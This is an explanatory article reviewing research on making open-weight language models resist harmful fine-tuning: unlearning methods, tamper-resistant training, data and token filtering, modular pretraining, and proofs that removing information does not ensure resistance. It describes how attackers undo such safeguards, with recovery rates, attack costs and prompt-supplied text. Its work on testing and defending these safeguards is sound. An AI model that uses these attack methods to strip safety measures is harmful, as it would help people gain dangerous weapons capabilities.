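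Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model has truly lost the answer, its weights should be no different, in any predictable way, from what they would have been had the answer been the other year. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the set of weights after the original training, and U is the unlearning process. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The equation therefore means that nobody, however skilled, could learn anything about the answer from the unlearned weights. Nobody can measure mutual information directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it from the share of held-out answers that returned.

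Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. In each test, they used 628 questions for fine-tuning and held back another 157. The questions covered historical dates, general academic subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They judged the methods at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, since unlearning that made the model useless for everything else would prove little.

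They then compared the unlearned model with the original after the same fine-tuning:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The attacker needed only a few hundred questions and a model small enough to fine-tune cheaply. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material had fallen to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the dates RMU was meant to remove.

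Deeb and Roger cite similar evidence from earlier work, including Łucki and colleagues (2024). In that work, attacks succeeded against unlearned models when they should have failed if the knowledge had been removed.

### Why erasure tends to leave the knowledge behind

The RMU loss helps to explain these results. It measures only the hidden states at one layer, so training can reduce it by scrambling those states without destroying the facts stored elsewhere in the network. Li and colleagues suspected this because they had altered only three layers, and they wrote that RMU perhaps obscures knowledge more than it unlearns it.

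Unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues described as adding a thin wrapper around capabilities the model already has. If unlearning adds a single wrapper that suppresses a whole subject, then retraining the model on some of the facts would weaken the suppression of the others too. That would explain why Deeb and Roger's models recovered answers they had not been retrained on.

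Researchers checked whether a more selective habit would be harder to undo. They taught a model random birthdays for invented people, then trained it to hide some of them while still giving others. They used different layers for the teaching and the hiding to make sure the model was hiding the birthdays and had not lost them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

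Unlearning worked better, however, when Deeb and Roger first taught a model birthdays through fine-tuning. After they used gradient difference or training on wrong answers to remove the birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. RMU failed even on this dataset. They suggest that knowledge added late may be superficial enough to remove, although they tried only one such dataset. The result is a reason to be wary of the many experiments that teach a model invented facts and then erase them, because a method can pass such a test and still fail to remove virology that a model learned over months of pretraining.

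The test works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next. A low recovery rate also wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, since a different attack might still recover it. All these experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. The 88% figure covers three methods on one generation of models, so it may not hold for others. Even so, because of this result, anyone who claims to have erased something from a model now has to prove it.

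### Training against simulated attackers

If fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, a developer can try to build the safeguard with fine-tuning in mind. This turns unlearning into a contest between two players. The defender chooses weights θ, the attacker chooses the most damaging way to alter them, and the defender wants the result to be as harmless as possible even then:

minimise over θ: the maximum over attacks of harm(attack(θ))

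Mathematicians call this a min-max problem. No developer can solve it exactly because there are too many possible attacks to find the worst. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, replaced the worst attack with an average over a sample of attacks. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), minimises

λ₁ · average over sampled attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

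L_TR is low when the model remains safe after the attack, L_retain is low when it remains useful, and the two λs set how much weight each loss gets.

The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains the model further over many rounds (750 in the main experiments). In each round, the developer simulates attacks on the current model, each consisting of 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and measures how much dangerous ability returns. The developer then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attacks would restore less of that ability, while keeping the hidden states on harmless text close to what they were.

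The results depend heavily on what L_TR rewards. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible words. This uncertainty eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

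They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which differed from those used in training. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP before and after the attacks, as a percentage, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
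| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

In biology, the attacks restored about six-sevenths of what RMU had removed but only a sixth of what TAR had. This was a large advance, but TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Developers who spend heavily to gain a few points over a rival will not readily accept that loss.

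The averages also make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works, and TAR was weaker against some attacks that differed from those in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues believe that developers can patch such gaps as they find them, but a patch would not protect weights already released.

The tests also don't cover every attack that an attacker could afford. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude only attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, since those attackers could train their own model. The range between 500 steps of fine-tuning and that level of spending is very wide, and the tests cover only the low end of it.

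TAR can also protect a model's refusals, but it was less effective at this. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same test on circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that trains the model so that its hidden states on harmful requests lie at right angles to the original ones. This interrupts the computation that would have produced a harmful answer. Circuit breaking barely affected the model's conversational ability and resisted hostile prompts well, but after fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time. On its own, it withstood fine-tuning no better than the refusal training it was meant to improve on, although researchers have since combined it with filtered training data.

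Deeb and Roger also tested a rival defence called RepNoise, which aims to make fine-tuning harder by turning a model's hidden states on harmful text into noise. Using a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, they had to search more widely for effective settings than they had with other methods, but they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the undefended original. The wider search adds only a little to an attacker's work.

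### What newer defences have been tested against

By 2026, another kind of defence aimed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. A method called SEAM trains the model so that changes that would make it more harmful also make it worse at everything else. It compares two gradients, the directions in which the weights would move to improve on harmful text and on ordinary text, and pushes them to point in opposite directions. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful text should then end up with a broken model.

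Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) independently tested SEAM and TAR in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They noted that trivial adjustments to the fine-tuning could already defeat such defences, and found that an attacker didn't need to fine-tune at all. Two well-known attacks that need little compute and no fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and benchmark.

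On one benchmark, TAR gave a good deal of protection against this kind of attack and SEAM gave little. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the attack raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5% to 26% with TAR, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 13% to 85% with ordinary refusal training. TAR's advantage on the other benchmarks is less certain. For one of them, Kuo and colleagues give the success rate of harmful requests with TAR after the attack as 33% in one table and 77% in another.

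These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. This is reasonable because an attacker can easily try many variants on a downloaded model, and ten well-chosen ones achieved 85% of the full effect on average. Kuo and colleagues then added a countermeasure to the training, which lowered the success rates by 10–20%.

Their experiment concerns refusal and doesn't directly test whether TAR keeps erased knowledge from returning. They also trained their own copies of TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, so the original recipe might have done better. But the results do undermine the assumption behind both defences, that an attacker has to train the model to make it dangerous. When the knowledge is already in the weights, blocking one way of getting it out leaves others available.

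A defence from September 2026 tries to block the learning itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, begin from the observation that ordinary unlearning controls what a model can do on the day of release but not how quickly it can change afterwards. They prove a bound on how much one small step of fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a forbidden subject:

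gain ≤ η · k · ‖g_S‖ + terms of order η²

Here η is the step size, k is how steeply the score can respond to changes in the weights, and g_S is the part of the attacker's gradient in directions that affect the forbidden subject. Unlearning lowers the attacker's starting score but does not necessarily make g_S small. The bound covers one step under idealised conditions, so it identifies a weakness but does not guarantee that any defence will survive a long attack.

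In a small experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues took a two-billion-parameter model that had never seen certain facts about invented authors. They applied four unlearning methods to it, using a few of those facts, and then fine-tuned each version on others. Fine-tuning raised a measure of how readily the model reproduced the facts from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with a method called NPO. Since the model had never known these facts, fine-tuning must have taught them, so unlearning had not stopped the model from learning. This differs from the failure that Deeb and Roger found, in which fine-tuning uncovered knowledge the model already had.

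Gradient sealing relies on the fact that many units in a neural network hardly change their output in response to a small change in input when that input is far below zero. Fine-tuning uses these changes in output to work out how to adjust the weights, so almost no learning signal passes through a unit in this state. The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and notes which units become more active. The developer then trains the original model to push the inputs to those units far below zero on forbidden text, while other terms in the loss suppress the forbidden answers the model currently gives and protect its general ability.

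Early evidence suggests that the right units can be found, but that blocking them only partly solves the problem. The units that changed most in the disposable copy also tended to change most in a later attack with different facts, with a correlation of 0.617. When Li, Wang and colleagues completely blocked learning through the top tenth of these units, the attacker's gain fell by about 24%. They report that the full method resists fine-tuning better than earlier unlearning methods on WMDP and on the invented authors, across several families of models. But the developers ran these tests themselves, on a method only weeks old, and earlier defences also looked strongest before outsiders tried them. Sealing also acts on learning by gradients, which the attacks in Kuo and colleagues' study did not use. If dangerous knowledge is already in the weights, the method still relies on suppression to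 keep people from reaching it by other means.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

All these defences keep the network that learned the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025 to replace it. The developer applies a usual unlearning method, distils the unlearned model into a fresh network, and releases only the new network to the public.

Distilling an unlearned model into a new network makes the unlearning hold up better against fine-tuning. The unlearned model may keep its knowledge of virology in its weights even when none of it appears in its answers. The new network starts from random weights and learns only from those answers, so knowledge that was only suppressed in the old model can be much closer to absent in the new one.

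However, the copy can only be as clean as the outputs it learns from. After RMU, Zephyr-7B still scored 31.2% on the biology questions, a little above guessing, and a copy could inherit whatever knowledge that difference represents. An attacker with the right texts can also teach the subject to a clean copy. But the attacker then has to find those texts and pay for the training, which is the burden unlearning was originally supposed to impose.

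Distillation also makes unlearning more expensive for the developer. RMU needs a few hundred updates to three layers of an existing model, whereas distillation means training an entire network again and accepting that the copy may be less capable than the original. This loses much of the savings that made unlearning attractive. Since the developer has to train a new network anyway, the fair comparison is with one trained without the dangerous text.

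## Whether a model can be kept from learning what is dangerous

Some developers say they already filter dangerous text out of their training data. OpenAI writes in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But companies rarely say what they removed or how well it worked. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from researchers who have compared models trained with and without the dangerous text.

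### Training a model on filtered text

A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so any filter has to use little computation per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents in two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on dual-use biology, which Li and colleagues had gathered as the biology forget set for WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then separated the remaining documents about the dangerous subject from those that merely mentioned a pathogen. Running the classifier took about 0.8% of the computation needed to train the model.

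They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mix with more instructive and specialised material. One model was trained on all of this data. When filtering data for the others, they chose to remove too much rather than too little. For one model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later ones. For a third, they used the same strict filter on the web text but used the classifier on the later material, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%.

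A model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which they measure the probability the model assigns to each option without showing it the options side by side.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, lowered scores further. Filtering caused no measurable loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or subjects other than biology. Removing a twelfth of the training documents could still have effects that these tests don't detect.

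### Resistance to retraining

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better than models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the biology forget set, so the simulated attacker had the kind of text the filter was designed to catch. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had learned some of the missing biology but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier defences had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

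The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which didn't change their scores on dangerous biology. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking in models that relied on it. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but it couldn't teach a filtered model virology this way.

An attack that manipulated a filtered model's internal activity was surprisingly effective at raising its multiple-choice scores, but did not raise its scores on the harder test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples.

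The researchers also tested whether teaching the models false biology worked better than leaving them ignorant. They used a language model to rewrite the forget set with errors, then mixed the result into the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suggest that even wrong text about biology may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

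### What recovery costs

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences but little compared with training a model. The attack used about 1/1,800 of the tokens that went into the model in the first place. It took 17 hours on two high-end processors. If each rents for $4 an hour, the bill is

2 × 17 × $4 = $136.

An attack ten times as long would cost $1,360. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, so computing power is not a real obstacle. They think the protection comes from the text being hard to obtain.

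As evidence, they cite the $200,000 or more spent on making WMDP. Spread over 24,453 documents, that is about $8 each. But the money also paid for the exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the biology forget set draws on scientific papers that already existed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the text cost $20,000 and the computing $136, the text would account for more than 99% of the recovery cost.

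That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Dangerous material is harder to find than the harmless proxy, and telling a working method from a mistaken one takes expertise. But an attacker might need far fewer documents. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and the damage it does is not well understood.

Even if the $20,000 estimate is right, that cost will stop a bored teenager but not a well-funded group, which could then share the dataset or the retrained model. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous text is scarce and the people who have it don't share it.

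### Text supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data keeps the model from learning it, but the model can still read that material if the attacker supplies it in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered one both did well on the open-book questions.

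Circuit breaking helped here because it also acts on dangerous text in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book questions. But fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking, and once that protection is gone, the model can use the abstract again. No tested defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

In a 2025 footnote, Kyle O'Brien and his coauthors played down the danger from models with search tools, reasoning that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model's help. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, now calls the footnote a failure of foresight, based too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He points out that although he can write code himself, AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously.

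His example shows why having the text is different from being able to use it. A novice with a stack of virology papers may not understand them, notice where they conflict or work out why an experiment failed. A capable model might help with all of that, even if it had no prior knowledge of the papers. As models get better at working from documents they are given, this lack of prior knowledge will hinder an attacker less.

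For a hosted model, the same property can be useful. A provider could filter the training data for the model everyone uses, then let the model search a database of dual-use research only when it is working for a vetted scientist. But whoever runs an open-weight model decides what it may read.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude because a long article on farming may contain one dangerous paragraph, and the filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole article. Models can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

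Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens from the training data. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a proxy and tried to remove knowledge of it while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

To find the medical tokens, the researchers first used a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health". They labelled a sample of text this way and used it to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" might refer to an infection or a computer program. The researchers then either let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced the tokens with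 a blank, which worked better.

They express the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computing C, reaches a certain prediction error L on medical text. Let C₀(L) be the computing that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. Then

slowdown = C ÷ C₀(L).

The slowdown from filtering is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of roughly 7,000 for their largest model when they removed tokens. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

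These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because the researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computing grew roughly with the square of the model's size. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model √30, or 5.5, times smaller, with some 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model 84 times smaller, with about 21 million. That is below the smallest size in their main series, so the exact figure probably depends on extending the trend beyond the measurements, but the gap between the two methods is large either way.

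On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers were often nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their performance fell slightly in biology and was unaffected in other subjects.

The slowdown describes how little medicine a model has learned by its release. It doesn't mean an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing to teach it. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much text as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU to catch up with the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

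### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

To see whether filtering makes a model harder to align, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing health questions twice as often with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

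Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. Recognising toxic language is harder, because an insult can consist entirely of common words. This would explain why other researchers got the opposite results when they filtered toxic text.

The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered model at finer distinctions within medicine, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse the whole subject but would struggle to make it refuse one branch and discuss another. Filtering and refusal training can still be combined, and someone who strips the refusals from a filtered model is left with a model that doesn't know the subject.

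### How good the filter has to be

All these results depend on correctly identifying the text to remove. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. A large model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but it loses some general ability.

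An experiment at Anthropic shows that a classifier's test results can be misleading. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to look for, was the most accurate on the test documents, but a language model had written those documents. On the real training data, a smaller classifier worked better alone than with Claude as a second check on the text it flagged. With Claude's check added, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained without any filtering.

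With that classifier, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

of what the model knew beyond guessing. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or other harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues present this as a success, and it does show that a company can filter a real training set without obvious harm. But the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and two-thirds of that small amount survived. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring back the rest.

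A more basic limitation of classifiers is that they look for text about a dangerous subject, which may not be the text that teaches a dangerous ability. Data attribution is meant to find the text that teaches the ability, by estimating how much each piece of training text contributed to a model's behavior. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP forget set, and scored each token's contribution to the model's answers on biosecurity. They then retrained it without the most influential tenth of the tokens. Its error on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth.

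This could lead to filters that remove more of the ability while cutting less text. But Quirke and colleagues traced a short round of fine-tuning, and tracing a full pretraining run the same way would take far more work.

### Confining or suppressing knowledge during training

A developer can keep dangerous text in the training data but control which part of the network learns from it. Ordinary training lets every document adjust weights throughout the network. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer reserves part of the network and blocks text labelled as dangerous from adjusting the rest. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part. The work on removable modules by AE Studio and Anthropic has the same aim.

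This approach could cope with missed labels better than an ordinary filter, which lets the whole network learn from any document it misses. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in virology, it may also take up much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Rathi and Radford note that gradient routing and its successor, published by Shilov and colleagues in 2025, could provide this kind of robustness. A developer could also get two models from one training run, keeping the complete one on its servers and publishing the one without the reserved part. But it is hard to ensure that deleting the reserved part also deletes the knowledge, since the rest of the network trains alongside it and may learn some of the same things.

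Another approach is to train the model to be worse at a subject while it is still learning everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of their training tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The simplest unlearning methods use the same backwards training, but *DETER* spreads it across the whole of pretraining.

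They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to lower each model's error on unseen medical papers to that of an unfiltered model. The results below are for models of about one billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Compared with document filtering | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1× | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5× | 1.13 |
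| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2× | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 | 20.4× | 0.59 |

Recovery took about 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone, and DETER harmed biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did. Its advantage also grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. But all these amounts are small. At 7,000 tokens per research paper, an attacker needed about 300 papers to undo DETER and about 15 to undo document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their attacks undid every method they tested.

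The 15-paper figure is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models still lagged after 300 million tokens, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. O'Brien and colleagues used a model nearly seven times as large, trained it on far more text and tested whether it could answer questions on a narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the wording of medical papers, so some of the quick recovery may come from the model learning how such papers are written rather than what they say. On medical questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest attack. Token counts are therefore useful for comparing defences within one experiment but a poor guide to how long a defence would last in general.

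### Why missing information is no guarantee

Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for unlearning, under which the weights should reveal nothing about the removed facts. A perfect filter meets a similar standard automatically. If D is the dangerous text and θ the weights of a model trained without it, then, provided the rest of the training data was gathered independently of D,

I(D; θ) = 0

where I is again mutual information. It would be convenient if this guaranteed that an attacker had a long way to go. In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that it doesn't.

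Their simplest counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is a · x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The model's error is

½(a − 1)²

and the slope of this error at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and the model gets every answer right. It contained no information about the answers, yet it recovered in the smallest possible number of steps.

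The model recovers so fast because it lacked only one connection. Similarly, a large model that has learned ordinary biology has the vocabulary, the concepts and much of the background needed to learn quickly from the missing papers, even though none of its weights depend on them.

A small change to the example shows why no measure of information can predict the speed of recovery. Let the output be a · b · x, where a and b are weights. If a = 0 and b = 1, one training step is again enough. If both weights are zero, the slope is zero in every direction, so ordinary training never changes them. Both versions give the same output and contain the same information, namely none, but their outputs respond differently when the weights change. A guarantee based on information alone has to cover both versions, so it cannot rule out recovery in one step.

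Rosati and colleagues also tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They modified the strictly filtered model in a way that left its outputs the same and required no extra data or training. They then briefly fine-tuned it on dangerous biology, with these results.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
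| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change closed the gap on the questions used for training and more than half of it on unseen ones. A change of the same kind could make the unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous text, learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the model happened to represent what it had learned.

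Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The remaining six-point gap on unseen questions is the better measure of what the models learned, and with only three runs of each attack, it could be real or noise. They ran 293 training updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000, and they used a basic training method whose results may not carry over to others. Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful, writing that their result limits what developers can certify, not whether filtering is useful. Still, the test shows that an attacker can remove a good part of the measured advantage with little effort. Developers who claim that a filtered model resists retraining now need to test it against attackers who prepare the model first.

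### From small models to frontier models

No public experiment has tested filtering on a frontier model against a determined attacker. The evidence comes from models with at most seven billion parameters, most of them far smaller, and from harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The models in *Deep Ignorance* weren't trained to follow instructions and couldn't search the web or work through a problem at length. O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the models passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test.

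Within that range, these defences seem to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering grew steadily with model size, and DETER's lead over plain filtering grew too. If those trends continued, filtering would be more effective on a frontier model than on any model in these experiments.

There are good reasons to doubt that filtering will keep becoming more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that it could improve up to some size and then get worse. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that slip past a filter may be enough to teach them. For the same reason, an attacker could teach a larger model with fewer documents. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models already needed less fine-tuning text to recover the filtered knowledge, relative to what it had taken to train them.

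A capable model might also work out dangerous information that was left out of its training data. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* online, a reader objected that a model could derive a dangerous method from general science if someone described the goal without naming it. The model would do this with the same reasoning it uses for other work, so a developer can't remove that ability without making the model less valuable.

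How serious this is depends on the kind of knowledge. Some facts follow from textbook principles, and a strong enough model will work them out. Others come from experiments, such as which of many plausible changes to an organism has a given effect. Reasoning can narrow the possibilities, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work or find a record of it, so filtering should stay effective longer for these facts. Removing all of medicine from the training data is a poor test of this, because it leaves a model much less to reason from than removing a few protocols and keeping the related biology would.

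Search tools raise the same difficulty in practice. If the filtered papers are on the open web, an agent can find and read them during its work, and the filter does little more than delay the attacker. If only a few laboratories have them, the agent won't find them. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in forcing a model to reason or search, because this leaves more evidence for a monitoring system to catch, but that helps only with hosted models.

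Companies have begun to filter the training data of models much larger than those in the experiments. According to O'Brien, Moonshot says it did this to limit the hacking ability of a new Kimi model, but he finds the reported results weak. He now worries that his own paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that developers will treat filtering as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He thinks a lasting defence would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and that this will take new science rather than more of the known techniques.

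## Which dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones

Most filtering experiments so far have removed biology or medicine. A classifier can recognise those subjects, and most users never need the parts that matter for weapons. Other kinds of misuse are harder to isolate. Breaking into a computer mostly takes a general skill that programmers use every day, and fraud takes little more than fluent writing. A model that produces illegal images may have learned to do so from lawful pictures.

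Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared several subjects within one model in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, AE Studio's work with Anthropic on removable modules. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Text on each of these four subjects always updated that subject's small module, but updated the rest of the network only about half the time. After training, they could switch off any module.

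They measured the effect as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training a normal model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ all the training the normal model received

A ratio of 1 means removal made no difference, and 0 means the model learned nothing about the subject. The ratio is roughly the inverse of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford used. With the modules off, the model was about as bad at the four subjects as models trained on filtered data, but nearly as good as a normal model at everything else. The method also removed the subjects more effectively than ordinary filtering when labels were missing. When half the training text had no label, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

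Even 0.60 is far from ignorance. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, so a model can predict much of a virology paper without knowing virology. They also tested resistance to fine-tuning with only half a million tokens, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiment shows that a developer can separate texts by subject with little harm to the rest of the model, but not that this also separates the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and adds that the company hasn't used the technique in any of its Claude models.

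### Biological and chemical weapons

Much of what a biological attacker would need from a model is specialised knowledge, such as how particular changes to a virus affect it and why a laboratory procedure fails. Few documents contain this knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues were able to filter it out of the training data without measurably reducing the model's performance in other subjects.

The loss affects a small group who work on vaccines, public health and defence against biological attack. They need some of the same facts as an attacker, because designing a vaccine that keeps working requires knowing how a virus might evade it. They can make up for some of the loss by putting papers in the prompt, and unlike a novice, they have those papers and the training to judge the model's answers.

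Broader removal does more damage to useful knowledge. For example, Zephyr-7B lost the introductory virology that students and nurses need after unlearning. Narrow filtering avoids some of this damage but leaves the model with more background knowledge that it can use to infer what is missing.

Researchers have tested the removal of chemical weapons knowledge less thoroughly. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning, and the filter tested at Anthropic covered chemical weapons only together with biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Removal is also likely to be harder, because chemical weapons draw heavily on ordinary chemistry. Nerve agents are related to common pesticides, and some poisonous gases are industrial products. A model useful to chemical engineers will probably keep more of the chemistry behind these weapons than a model useful to doctors would keep of virology.

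Advice on explosives is harder still to remove because it appears in so many places, including histories, mining manuals and internet forums. An attacker who couldn't get it from the model could find it by searching. A model may add more to the danger by encouraging someone already considering violence, which depends on its dispositions rather than on the information it can provide.

### Protein and genome models

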